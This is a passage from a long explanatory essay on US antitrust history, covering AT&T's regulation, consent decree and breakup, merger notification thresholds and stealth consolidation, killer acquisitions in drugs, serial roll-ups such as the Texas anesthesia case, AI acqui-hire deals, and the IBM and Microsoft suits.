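In 1934 Congress moved federal oversight of telephones to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while state commissions regulated local service. Regulators let telephone companies charge enough to cover their costs and earn a set return on their invested capital. Western Electric's prices, however, were essentially unregulated.

In the 1930s, the FCC's staff pointed out that regulating telephone rates could limit profits in one part of AT&T while customers paid for higher profits in another. Suppose Western Electric, which AT&T owned, made a switchboard for $100,000, including a normal profit, and sold it for $130,000 to a Bell operating company, which AT&T also owned. The operating company could recover the full $130,000 from its subscribers over time and earn its permitted return on that amount as well. AT&T would keep the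 extra $30,000 even though the operating company's rate of return looked normal.

Regulators also approved AT&T's tariffs, its official terms of service. These barred customers from attaching "foreign devices," meaning equipment that Western Electric had not made. AT&T cut off service to customers who used other companies' answering machines and tried to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a mouthpiece cover that kept people nearby from overhearing a call. There was an obvious technical reason to ban equipment that might damage the network, but it is hard to see how a mouthpiece cover could damage it.

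AT&T could move fast when it faced a serious competitor. By 1947 Philco, Raytheon, Western Union and others had applied for frequencies to build microwave relays, which could carry television signals between cities by radio. AT&T developed a good system of its own at record speed and opened a link between New York and Chicago in 1950. At the same time it claimed the best sites for relay towers, refused to connect other companies' systems to its network, and, to keep others out, persuaded the FCC to reserve key frequencies for common carriers, companies that offer service to the general public.

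State commissions had their own reason to protect AT&T. Crandall and Elzinga explain that regulators kept local rates low by shifting much of the cost of local networks onto long-distance calls. If a competitor took the profitable long-distance traffic, local rates might have had to rise, which elected officials would have disliked. So a commission might have preferred the monopoly even without regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

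### The 1949 suit and the letter from Bell Laboratories

On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. The department sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split it into three competing manufacturers, and require the Bell companies to buy equipment through competitive bidding. By the mid-1950s AT&T controlled 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and 98 percent of its long-distance ones. Western Electric made over 90 percent of telecommunications equipment.

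AT&T's best argument against a breakup was its military work. Its research subsidiary, Bell Laboratories, had helped develop Allied radar in the Second World War, and the company ran Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on nuclear weapons. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T, with the Defense Department's support, got the lawsuit frozen in early 1952 because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, AT&T began lobbying to have the case dropped.

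That year Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T "seriously threatens" Bell's national defense work. Wilson said postponing the case would not be enough and asked the Justice Department to look for a way to remove the danger. A congressional investigation later revealed that Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, had drafted the letter.

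The Defense Department did depend on Bell's research, and Wilson may have believed everything in the letter. But the letter, which looked like one department's advice to another, presented the defendant's own argument. Officials who wanted to know what harm a breakup would do had turned to Bell because Bell Laboratories knew more about its military work than anyone else within the government's reach, but Bell also had the most to lose from a breakup.

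Brownell asked AT&T for concessions it could make "with no real injury." In June 1954 the company submitted a list whose only major item was an offer to license its patents at reasonable royalties. Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, had suggested a month earlier that such licensing would be "only good window dressing," because Western Electric's position was already too strong for competitors to catch up.

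The consent decree of January 24, 1956, went somewhat further than the company's list. AT&T had to license its existing patents free to any applicant except three large companies that already had licensing agreements with it. It had to license later patents at reasonable royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications. But it kept Western Electric, which continued to supply the Bell companies. The Justice Department relied on the FCC to control that relationship.

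Barnes later defended the decree, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and the exclusion of other suppliers. In 1959 a House antitrust subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit." Investors seem to have thought it was good for AT&T. Crandall and Elzinga calculate that in the month after the decree, the company's stock returned 3.9 percent more than expected from general market movements. The case also contributed to the Tunney Act of 1974, which requires the government to publish its reasons for an antitrust consent decree and gives judges a role in reviewing the terms.

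### What free patents changed

The decree opened 7,820 patents to licensing, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, by Watzinger and colleagues' count. Scherer puts the number at roughly 9,000. Because the decree did not break up AT&T, economists can study the effect of the licensing on its own.

Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from the same years and technology classes that had received the same number of citations up to 1949. The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate through 1954. Bell's patents were then cited more often from 1955, when the terms of a settlement were becoming known, until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

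Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies in this period. The decree added 0.020, an increase of 17 percent. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, while older and larger companies increased theirs by about 6 percent. The companies excluded from the free licenses did not cite Bell's patents more often, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technologies is a less likely explanation for the increase.

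Almost none of the increase in innovation came from telecommunications. Companies could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but they had few possible customers because the Bell operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and would not connect anyone else's telephones. More than half of Bell's patents had their main use in other industries, such as electronics, where AT&T did not control the buyers. The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), likewise finds a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about.

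The extra patents may have been worth up to $5.8 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the article. That is an upper limit, because the working paper's method assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the decree.

The transistor, which Bell Laboratories invented in 1947, is a more complicated case because AT&T began licensing the patents in 1952, four years before the decree but while the government's suit was pending. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, find that use of the transistor spread rapidly after AT&T began licensing it and held symposia to teach other companies about the technology. A later cut in royalties made no further difference. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the government's suit with letting the independent semiconductor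 industry get started.

Crandall and Elzinga think the decree may have done harm by keeping AT&T out of computers. Bell Laboratories later developed the Unix operating system, and AT&T might have become a serious competitor to IBM and Microsoft. They also suggest that the ban slowed AT&T's work on digital telephone switches. This is hard to test, and Scherer attributes the delay to Bell Laboratories' failure to foresee how cheap integrated circuits would become. AT&T failed in the computer business when it entered after the breakup, and Crandall and Elzinga, who disclose that both had consulted for Microsoft on antitrust matters, accept that nobody can know whether it would have succeeded earlier.

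### The 1974 suit and the defense of official approval

A series of decisions about particular devices and services began to open the market. The Hush-A-Phone's maker won in court in 1956. In 1959 the FCC made more microwave frequencies available for private systems, and in 1968 it ruled for the makers of the Carterfone, a device that linked telephone calls to two-way radios. In 1969 it approved a microwave route by MCI, a small company that wanted to compete in long-distance service.

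These decisions allowed competitors to enter the market, but they still needed AT&T's cooperation. A call that crossed the country on MCI's towers had to begin and end on local lines, most of which Bell companies owned. Competitors complained that AT&T would not connect them on reasonable terms and that it cut prices only on routes where it faced competition.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again on November 20, 1974. AT&T then employed about a million people and held over 85 percent of both local and long-distance service and 82 percent of the equipment market. The complaint alleged that the company had used its local networks to shut out makers of telephone equipment and other long-distance carriers, and had steered its own purchases to Western Electric. The department had made largely the same accusations in 1949, except for those about long-distance service.

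AT&T's main defense was that its monopoly and structure resulted from deliberate public policy, and that the FCC had approved the practices in the complaint, either actively or by not objecting. It also said the restrictions protected the network from technical failures and from "cream-skimming." Regulators wanted AT&T to charge uniform prices, so busy routes that were cheap to serve helped pay for quiet routes that were expensive to serve. A competitor that served only the busy routes could undercut AT&T without being more efficient.

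The cream-skimming argument had some force, since the rates did contain these subsidies. The approval argument was weaker, because a regulator that fails to object may lack the staff or information to do so. In September 1981, after the government had presented its case, Judge Harold Greene refused to end the trial in AT&T's favor. He found that AT&T had monopoly power "notwithstanding regulation" and wrote that the FCC "may realistically be incapable of effectively regulating" a company so large and complex. AT&T could still rebut the government's evidence, but it now had good reason to expect to lose.

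The Defense Department again opposed a breakup, and others in the Reagan administration pressed for the case to end. This time the official in charge, antitrust division head William Baxter, held out. He had promised to litigate "to the eyeballs." *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) explains that he believed regulation itself gave AT&T a reason to monopolize. If regulators limit what a company earns on local service, it can make more money by using its local network to win business in markets with looser limits.

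AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement on January 8, 1982. AT&T would give up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional companies known as the "Baby Bells." It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and could now enter the computer business. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture telecommunications equipment. The separation took effect on January 1, 1984.

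Scherer finds it somewhat mysterious that AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. It probably feared that losing in court would bring many private suits for triple damages, and it overestimated its prospects in computers. Interest rates may also have mattered. High-quality corporate bonds paid about 14 percent at the time, more than regulators allowed the local companies to earn. If the permitted return was 12 percent, for example, every $1 million of new investment cost $140,000 a year to finance and earned $120,000. This made the local companies look like a burden, although the gap disappeared within a few years.

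The first official actions against Bell's purchases came in 1906. The recognition lag was therefore about 27 years if Bell's dominance began with the 1879 settlement, or 12 years if it began in 1894, when the last of its key early patents expired. The later lags depend on which remedy is counted. The Kingsbury commitment followed seven years after the 1906 actions but lasted only eight. For the 1956 decree, the action lag was 43 years and the remedy lag was seven. For the breakup, the action lag was 68 years and the remedy lag a little over nine.

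### Innovation after the breakup

Many people expected the breakup to damage Bell Laboratories. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this using patent data. They identified 232 technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared them with 6,144 other groups in the same broader categories. Patenting by US inventors followed similar trends in both sets of groups until 1982. From 1982 to 1990, it was 19 percent higher in the Bell groups than the comparison would predict, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to US inventors.

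The paper estimates how Bell's own research would have fared without the breakup by using a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted combination of the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matches Bell's record before 1982. Compared with this benchmark, Bell's successor companies filed about 107 (24 percent) fewer patents a year, but about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. The estimate of the overall decline is less certain than the main result because IBM makes up almost half of the benchmark, and the government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. That may have increased IBM's patenting, which would make Bell's decline look larger than it was.

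More patents do not always mean more invention, and the patent appeals court that Congress created in 1982 may have encouraged companies to file. But in a sample of telecommunications companies that excluded the Bell companies, research spending also rose after the breakup, from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. Leaving out software and data patents, which new rules might have affected, reduces the estimated increase in patenting only from 19 to 16 percent. Watzinger and Schnitzer applied a similar method to the breakup of Standard Oil and found a 15 percent increase in oil-related patenting.

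A monopolist can lose money by inventing something that replaces its own product. In 1934 Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if someone might record them. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) also notes that Finnish consumers had cell phones two years before Americans did, even though Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies. The paper cautions that the AT&T result is most relevant where competitors are ready to enter once the exclusion stops. Telecommunications had such competitors, and companies that already held patents produced most of the new patents.

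### Would an access rule have been enough?

The economist Robert Crandall argues in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) that a simple rule giving competitors equal access to local networks would have done as much as the breakup. Scherer's findings give his argument some support. Scherer credits most of the technical progress after 1982 to the FCC's decisions to let customers attach their own devices and let companies such as MCI build networks. He also found no significant change in the industry's productivity growth, which averaged 6.1 percent a year from 1952 to 1982 and 5.6 percent from 1985 to 2000. He concluded only that the breakup had done no perceptible harm.

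The patent studies cannot distinguish the effect of separating the local companies from the effect of requiring equal access, because the 1982 decree did both at the same time. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the FCC had already tried every conduct remedy available to it. But the FCC had not imposed the kind of equal access the decree required, so its earlier failures do not show that such a rule would have failed.

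Crandall's argument is stronger for long-distance service than for equipment. A regulator can order a local company to connect every carrier's calls on the same terms, though it would have to police a company with a strong reason to delay. Ordering a company to buy switches from its parent's competitors is much harder. An access rule alone would have left the Bell companies buying from Western Electric, which belonged to their owner. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

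In 1996 AT&T voluntarily spun off Western Electric and Bell Laboratories as Lucent Technologies, because other telephone companies had been reluctant to buy equipment from a competitor. The government had sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T in 1949. Mergers reduced the seven Baby Bells to four, and one of those, SBC, agreed to buy their former parent, AT&T, in 2005.

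## Laws meant to catch growth early, and the small steps that pass under them

Standard Oil and AT&T were already dominant when the federal government sued them. In the Clayton Act of 1914, Congress tried to let the government act sooner. Section 7 barred a company from buying a competitor's stock if the purchase "may" substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to stop monopolies in their "incipiency," while they were still forming. Congress also created the FTC that year and gave it power to enforce the rule.

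But Section 7 covered only stock, so a company could buy a competitor's factories and patents instead. The Supreme Court made this easier in 1926, when it ruled that a company that had illegally bought a competitor's stock could keep the competitor's assets if it used its votes to transfer them to itself before the FTC acted.

Congress closed the gap in 1950 with the Celler-Kefauver Act, which extended Section 7 to purchases of assets and to mergers between companies that did not compete directly. In its report, the House committee noted that a company might gain control of a market through a series of purchases rather than a single one, and said the government should be able to intervene partway through.

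### Brown Shoe and Von's Grocery

The Supreme Court applied the 1950 act as written. In Brown Shoe (1962), it blocked a merger between Brown, which made about 4 percent of the country's shoes, and Kinney, which made about 0.5 percent and ran a large chain of shoe stores. In 118 cities, the two companies together sold more than 5 percent of men's, women's or children's shoes. The Court reasoned that if it approved a merger at 5 percent, it might have to approve similar mergers by Brown's competitors, and the industry would become concentrated even though no single merger had looked decisive.

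In Von's Grocery (1966), the Supreme Court went further and ordered two Los Angeles supermarket chains, Von's and Shopping Bag, to separate, though together they had 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales. Its main reason was that the number of single-store grocers in the area had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000. According to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, the Los Angeles grocery market would have scored less than 300 after the merger, the same as a market with more than 33 equal companies. Justice Potter Stewart complained in his dissent that the only consistency he could find in such cases was that "the Government always wins."

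In 1968 the Justice Department published its first merger guidelines, which were nearly as strict. Even in a market that was not highly concentrated, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger if a company with a 20 percent market share bought one with 2 percent.

### Advance notice from 1976

Winning in court did not always undo a merger. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times. Because courts find it hard to separate businesses that have already combined, companies had good reason to close deals quickly and quietly, in what lawyers called "midnight mergers."

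Before 1976, the federal antitrust agencies often learned about mergers from the press. Senator Philip Hart pointed out in 1975 that they might miss a merger if the *Wall Street Journal* didn't report it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to notify both agencies before a large merger and then wait, usually for up to 30 days. The Act didn't change the legal test for a merger, and the agencies could still challenge deals that companies didn't have to report.

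The act exempted most mergers because of their size. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption is meant to save everyone time and money, on the assumption that small deals are unlikely to harm competition. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, the economist Thomas Wollmann objects that many large industries consist of small local markets. For example, a town might have only two kidney dialysis centers, worth $3 million to $5 million each, and one could eliminate local competition by buying the other.

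### The case about false alarms

Courts and agencies began to apply antitrust law less strictly just as the notification system started. In 1974 the Supreme Court had allowed a merger of coal producers despite high market shares, and from 1977 it loosened several other antitrust rules. The ideas behind these changes came largely from the Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago that included Robert Bork, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook.

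They argued that a merged chain with 7.5 percent of a city's grocery sales can't raise prices, because shoppers can easily go elsewhere. The most likely reasons for such a merger are therefore lower costs or better management, and blocking it protects less efficient stores at their customers' expense. Small grocers in Los Angeles were closing largely because people with cars and refrigerators preferred supermarkets. In Brown Shoe, the Court had acknowledged that protecting small businesses might raise prices, and said that Congress had accepted this. Bork replied that antitrust law should serve consumers alone, partly because judges have no principled way to decide how much consumers should pay to keep a small shop open.

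On this view, high concentration is also weak evidence of harm. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that if a few companies are much better than the rest, they will grow and earn high profits without doing anything wrong.

A test meant to stop harmful mergers can also block harmless ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed mergers would harm competition, and that a court's test catches 4 of them but also wrongly condemns a fifth of the harmless ones. The court will block 23 mergers, of which 19 were harmless. Other companies will abandon good mergers because they expect to lose in court. Easterbrook argued in 1984 that these errors last longer than the error of allowing harm, because a monopolist's high prices attract new competitors, which eventually bring prices down, while a mistaken precedent binds other courts and the market doesn't correct it.

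The argument is a particular problem for laws meant to stop market power early, because the earlier a court acts, the less evidence it has, and most companies with 7 percent of a market never reach 50 percent. The Chicago school also saw benefits in an active market for companies, where the threat of a takeover disciplines poor managers and the chance of selling to a larger company encourages people to found and fund new ones.

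This argument is persuasive about Von's Grocery but less so about a company that keeps buying others. The market self-correction Easterbrook describes depends on new competitors staying independent, and a dominant company can buy them as they appear. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the law responds. Blocking a merger destroys whatever benefits it had, while requiring notice adds a filing and a short delay. Even Bork accepted that very large mergers between competitors should remain illegal, and McGee had pointed to mergers to explain Standard Oil's monopoly.

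In 1982 the Justice Department, under its antitrust chief William Baxter, issued new merger guidelines based on the HHI, a measure of market concentration. The department would rarely challenge a merger if the index stayed below 1,000, so a merger like Von's would have gone through. The Supreme Court never overruled the 1960s cases, but later courts made it much easier for companies to rebut evidence based on market shares.

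### Twenty purchases of two points each

Suppose a company has 12 percent of a regional market worth $2 billion a year, and 44 other companies have 2 percent each. The first company buys 20 of the others, one at a time, for $60 million each, and keeps every customer. In 2026, companies generally do not have to report a deal worth less than about $134 million, and purchases from unrelated sellers are not added together, so the buyer files nothing.

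A purchase raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. The first purchase adds 48 points (2 × 12 × 2), and the twentieth adds 200 (2 × 50 × 2).

| Purchase | Buyer's share afterward | Rise in HHI | HHI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14% | 48 | 368 |
| 5th | 22% | 80 | 640 |
| 10th | 32% | 120 | 1,160 |
| 15th | 42% | 160 | 1,880 |
| 20th | 52% | 200 | 2,800 |

The buyer spends $1.2 billion in total, about nine times the reporting threshold, and ends up with more than half the market. If it had bought the same 40 percentage points of market share in a single deal, it would have had to report a merger that raised the HHI by 2,480.

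Even officials who knew about every purchase might have seen no obvious point to step in. Under the 1968 guidelines, they would have objected by the fifth purchase. Under the 2010 guidelines, they would have presumed harm only if the HHI ended above 2,500 and rose by *more than* 200, and none of the 20 purchases would have met that test. Under the 2023 guidelines, they would presume harm if the merged company had over 30 percent of the market and the HHI rose by more than 100, which first happens at the tenth purchase.

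### What happened when the threshold rose

In 2001 Congress raised the main reporting threshold to $50 million. Sources give the old threshold as $10 million or $15 million because the original act used one figure for the target's assets and the other for the price. Notifications fell by 70 percent after the change, which gave economists a way to test how much notification matters.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared mergers that no longer needed notice with larger ones that always had. Within each group, he separated mergers between companies in the same industry from other mergers. If the new threshold had encouraged competitors to combine, same-industry mergers should have risen relative to others only in the newly exempt group. A general merger boom would have raised the number of larger deals too.

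The data covered about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. The *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) estimates that there were 324 more of these mergers a year. Over ten years, the extra deals consolidated more than $50 billion of US output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). Leaving out software companies, or all deals above $150 million, barely changed the estimates.

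Most of the effect came from weaker deterrence. The agencies blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, far too few to account for 324. Companies apparently attempted deals that they would not have proposed if they had expected the government to review them.

The study left out mergers with undisclosed prices, which are the majority. Wollmann's later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that same-industry deals with undisclosed prices also rose after 2001, and that companies began to keep more prices secret. With these deals included, exempt mergers between competitors consolidated an estimated $658 billion of output from the 2001 change through 2011, more than double the estimate without them. Dialysis, funeral homes, veterinary services and car dealers all had high proportions of such mergers.

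Stapp accepts that the threshold change increased merger activity but says the 2019 study does not show harm. The study's industry codes are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies with the same code may not be rivals. Some of the extra mergers may have been useful ones that filing costs or fear of a mistaken challenge had held back. Wollmann had acknowledged that the study could not compare the costs and benefits of the higher threshold.

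The dialysis study largely answers this, at least for one industry. It covers about 4,000 changes in the ownership of dialysis centers from 1996 to 2017, and companies had to report roughly half of them. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose centers near home, so the markets are easy to identify. When a reportable purchase would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced a sale of the center in almost 90 percent of cases. The FTC almost never did so when the purchase was exempt, even if it created a local monopoly.

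Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so a center with less competition has more reason to cut quality than to raise prices. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Both rates had been stable before. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced roughly $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The benefit figure comes from a model and leaves out companies' filing costs, but those would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefits.

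*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* follows industries for two decades after the change and finds a shift toward larger deals within the same industry and toward repeat buyers. Manufacturing and services responded in sharply different ways, so the dialysis results may not apply everywhere.

### Buying a project to end it

Small purchases can also remove a competitor that has not sold anything yet. Suppose a drug company earns $100 million from its only product, and a start-up needs to spend another $30 million to finish a competing drug. If the start-up succeeds, it will earn $60 million and the older company's earnings will fall to $50 million. The project is therefore worth $30 million to the start-up after development costs. If the older company owned both drugs, it would earn $120 million, so finishing the second would add only $20 million in earnings and cost $30 million. It does best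 to buy the project for, say, $40 million and close it, which protects $50 million of its earnings.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behavior in more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Projects in overlapping purchases were 23.4 percent less likely to continue than those in other purchases, although the two groups had developed at similar rates beforehand. The difference appeared mainly when the buyer faced few competitors and its own patent had years left, so a new rival would have cost it the most.

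Overlapping deals also clustered just below the reporting threshold, while other deals did not. Companies eventually launched 1.8 percent of the projects in deals up to 5 percent below the threshold and abandoned 94.6 percent. Just above it, they launched 9.1 percent and abandoned 83.3 percent. No such gap appeared around an invented threshold at a lower price, so the small difference in price is unlikely to explain it. The law forbids structuring a deal to avoid notification, but a buyer can still negotiate a lower price.

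The paper estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions it studied were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. It checks several innocent explanations, such as buyers wanting the scientists rather than the drug, but only 22 percent of the target companies' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed fewer patents afterward. Patients lose when a promising drug disappears, but the overall effect on welfare is uncertain because the prospect of a sale may encourage more people to start drug projects.

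### The 616 technology deals

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe the purchases they had made from 2010 to 2019 without reporting them. The agency's 2021 study analyzed 616 deals worth at least $1 million each, or about one a month for each company.

Sixty-five percent of the deals cost between $1 million and $25 million. More than half of the targets that gave staff numbers had ten or fewer full-time employees outside sales. At least 39 percent of the targets whose age was known were less than five years old. More than three quarters of the deals temporarily barred founders and key employees from competing with the buyer, which matters when the founders are the people most likely to start another rival.

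Lowering the threshold would not have caught every deal, because ninety-four were already above it but qualified for other exemptions. The study also did not cover whether any of the purchases had harmed competition, and a ten-person company might never have become a serious rival. Even when regulators are notified of a deal, they don't always block it, as the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases show.

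### Judging the series as a whole

The main recent American test of serial acquisitions concerns anesthesia in Texas. The private equity firm Welsh Carson set up U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP), which bought one practice after another, a strategy investors call a roll-up. The FTC sued both companies on September 21, 2023, more than a decade after the purchases began. It alleged that USAP had bought nearly every large anesthesia practice in the state, and that patients and insurers were paying tens of millions of dollars more each year as a result. The purchases included more than a dozen practices with about 1,000 doctors, according to Brach Eichler's *FTC Reaches Deal to Restore Competition in Texas Anesthesia Market* (2026), a law firm's summary of the allegations.

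The FTC challenged the purchases individually and also argued that the series as a whole was unlawful monopolization. In 2024 the judge let the case against USAP continue but dismissed Welsh Carson because, Healthcare Dive reports, he did not consider private equity firms responsible for what their portfolio companies do. The FTC threatened to sue Welsh Carson in its own administrative court, and the firm settled. Becker's ASC Review reports in *FTC settles antitrust case against US Anesthesia Partners’ parent company* that the firm agreed to limit its involvement in USAP and give notice of certain future deals.

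USAP itself reached an agreement in principle in April 2026. The FTC kept the terms confidential but said they would restore a competitive market if the company carried them out. USAP said it had strong defenses and wanted to avoid disrupting patient care. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas then paused the case through November 18 (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay Litigation*, 2026). If the settlement holds, Texas may get more competition, but the case won't produce a trial ruling to guide other courts on how to judge a roll-up.

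The merger guidelines that the two federal agencies issued in December 2023 take the same approach as the FTC's complaint. Under them, when a merger is part of a series, the agencies may examine the whole series, including the company's past deals and its plans. The Trump administration's FTC kept the guidelines in February 2025, but they do not bind courts or require companies to report anything. A separate rule expanded what companies must tell the agencies when they file, but a Texas court struck it down and the FTC appealed.

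Australia made merger notification mandatory in January 2026. Its thresholds add up a buyer's purchases over three years if the targets sold the same or substitutable products, but leave out very small targets. As introduced, the rules require a filing if the buyer and target together have at least A$200 million in Australian sales and the targets' combined sales reach A$50 million.

If each target in the example of the twenty purchases had sales of A$40 million, the first purchase would not require a filing, but the second would bring the total to A$80 million and require one if it came within three years of the first. The regulator may also assess the combined effect of the purchases, not just the effect of the latest one. A buyer could still avoid filing by spacing out its deals, but completing all twenty would then take decades.

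### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

All of these rules were designed for cases where one company buys another. Since 2024 several large technology companies have instead hired an AI start-up's founders and much of its staff and licensed its technology, while the start-up itself stays with its old investors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid about $650 million, more than five times the US reporting threshold at the time, mostly for the license.

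Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and the coding company Windsurf in 2025. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's chief executive. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion.

American notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets. Hiring people is neither, and a license generally does not count as an asset purchase if the seller can license the same technology to others. A deal that combines hiring with such a license therefore generally doesn't have to be reported, however large the payment. The FTC's study of 616 deals also left out hiring events, so its count would have missed an arrangement like Inflection's.

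Treating hiring as a merger calls for caution, because employees benefit when they can move to a better job, and an official who could block a group of hires could also trap people in a failing company. A nonexclusive license also leaves the technology available to others. But a start-up that has lost its founders and most of its engineers may have little chance of competing, whatever it still owns.

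In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had acquired enough of Inflection's team and know-how for the arrangement to count as a merger under British law. It then cleared the deal, because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and the company had not been a strong competitor.

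## IBM and Microsoft, 1969 to 2012

Computer markets often change faster than courts can decide cases about them. The Justice Department's monopolization suit against IBM lasted thirteen years and ended without a judgment. The department's 1998 suit against Microsoft moved much faster, but by the time it ended, almost all web users were using Microsoft's browser.

### The IBM suit

IBM dominated automatic data processing with its punched-card machines before anyone sold electronic computers. Remington Rand introduced the first commercial general-purpose computer in 1951, but IBM had a large sales force already serving business customers. By 1955 IBM had 75 percent of installations, according to Scherer, who later testified for the government in its case against IBM. Customers built their operations around IBM's software and data formats, which made switching expensive.

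Most IBM customers leased their computers because they worried that the machines would become obsolete. If IBM brought out a better machine, they would cancel their leases on older ones, so IBM tended to hold back new models until a competitor became a serious threat. In the 1960s it introduced the System/360, a family of computers with standard connections, and other companies began making disk drives, tape drives and memory that plugged into them. IBM charged little for its basic computers and a lot for these add-ons. It responded to the new competitors with deep price cuts, leases designed to lock customers in, and design changes that could stop competitors' equipment from working.

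The Justice Department sued IBM on January 17, 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration. The trial began six years later and continued into 1981. William Baxter dropped the case on the day of the AT&T settlement in January 1982, calling it "an expensive and ultimately futile endeavor." He did so partly because the industry had changed. Digital Equipment and others had beaten IBM in minicomputers, IBM had lost its lead in the most powerful scientific machines, and personal computers were beginning to sell.

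*U.S. Antitrust's Greatest Misses* (Melugin 2021), a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that the suit against IBM wasted money and probably raised prices. A company may keep its prices low to win customers it expects to keep for years. If it expects a court to reduce its market share, it gains less from low prices and may earn more by charging more right away. The logic is sound, but the paper has no price data to show that IBM did this. Higher prices would also have made it easier for competitors to enter.

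The law professor Tim Wu thinks the threat of antitrust action led IBM to decide in 1968 to sell its software separately from its computers, and that this opened the way for an independent software industry. Melugin replies that IBM had a commercial reason to charge for software because its software costs were rising quickly. The decision also came before the suit, so only the expectation of a suit could have influenced it.

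IBM's former chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote in his memoirs that the complaint had merit at first and that IBM gave up many of its harsher tactics on its own. He thought technological change had worn away whatever monopoly power the company had. His account suggests the suit restrained IBM somewhat, but IBM's own mistakes probably mattered more. After the case ended, IBM delayed using Intel's new 80386 processor in its personal computers to protect sales of its larger machines. Compaq began using the chip seven months before IBM did, and IBM quickly lost its lead in personal computers.

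The European Commission, which enforces European competition law, had brought a parallel case. It continued the case despite pressure from Washington and settled in August 1984. IBM agreed to sell its computers without most of the add-on memory and to tell other manufacturers in advance how to connect their equipment.

### Microsoft's operating system

IBM was late to personal computers and hurried to introduce its first one in August 1981. It licensed the operating system, MS-DOS, from Microsoft, then a small company, instead of writing its own. Microsoft had bought nonexclusive rights to the software from Seattle Computer Products for $50,000 and later paid $925,000 for exclusive rights. IBM's contract let Microsoft license MS-DOS to other manufacturers, and many of them began to sell computers compatible with IBM's.

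Scherer mentions only the rush to catch up as a reason IBM did not demand exclusive rights. IBM was still defending the antitrust suit at the time, but Scherer does not say that the suit discouraged it from demanding them.

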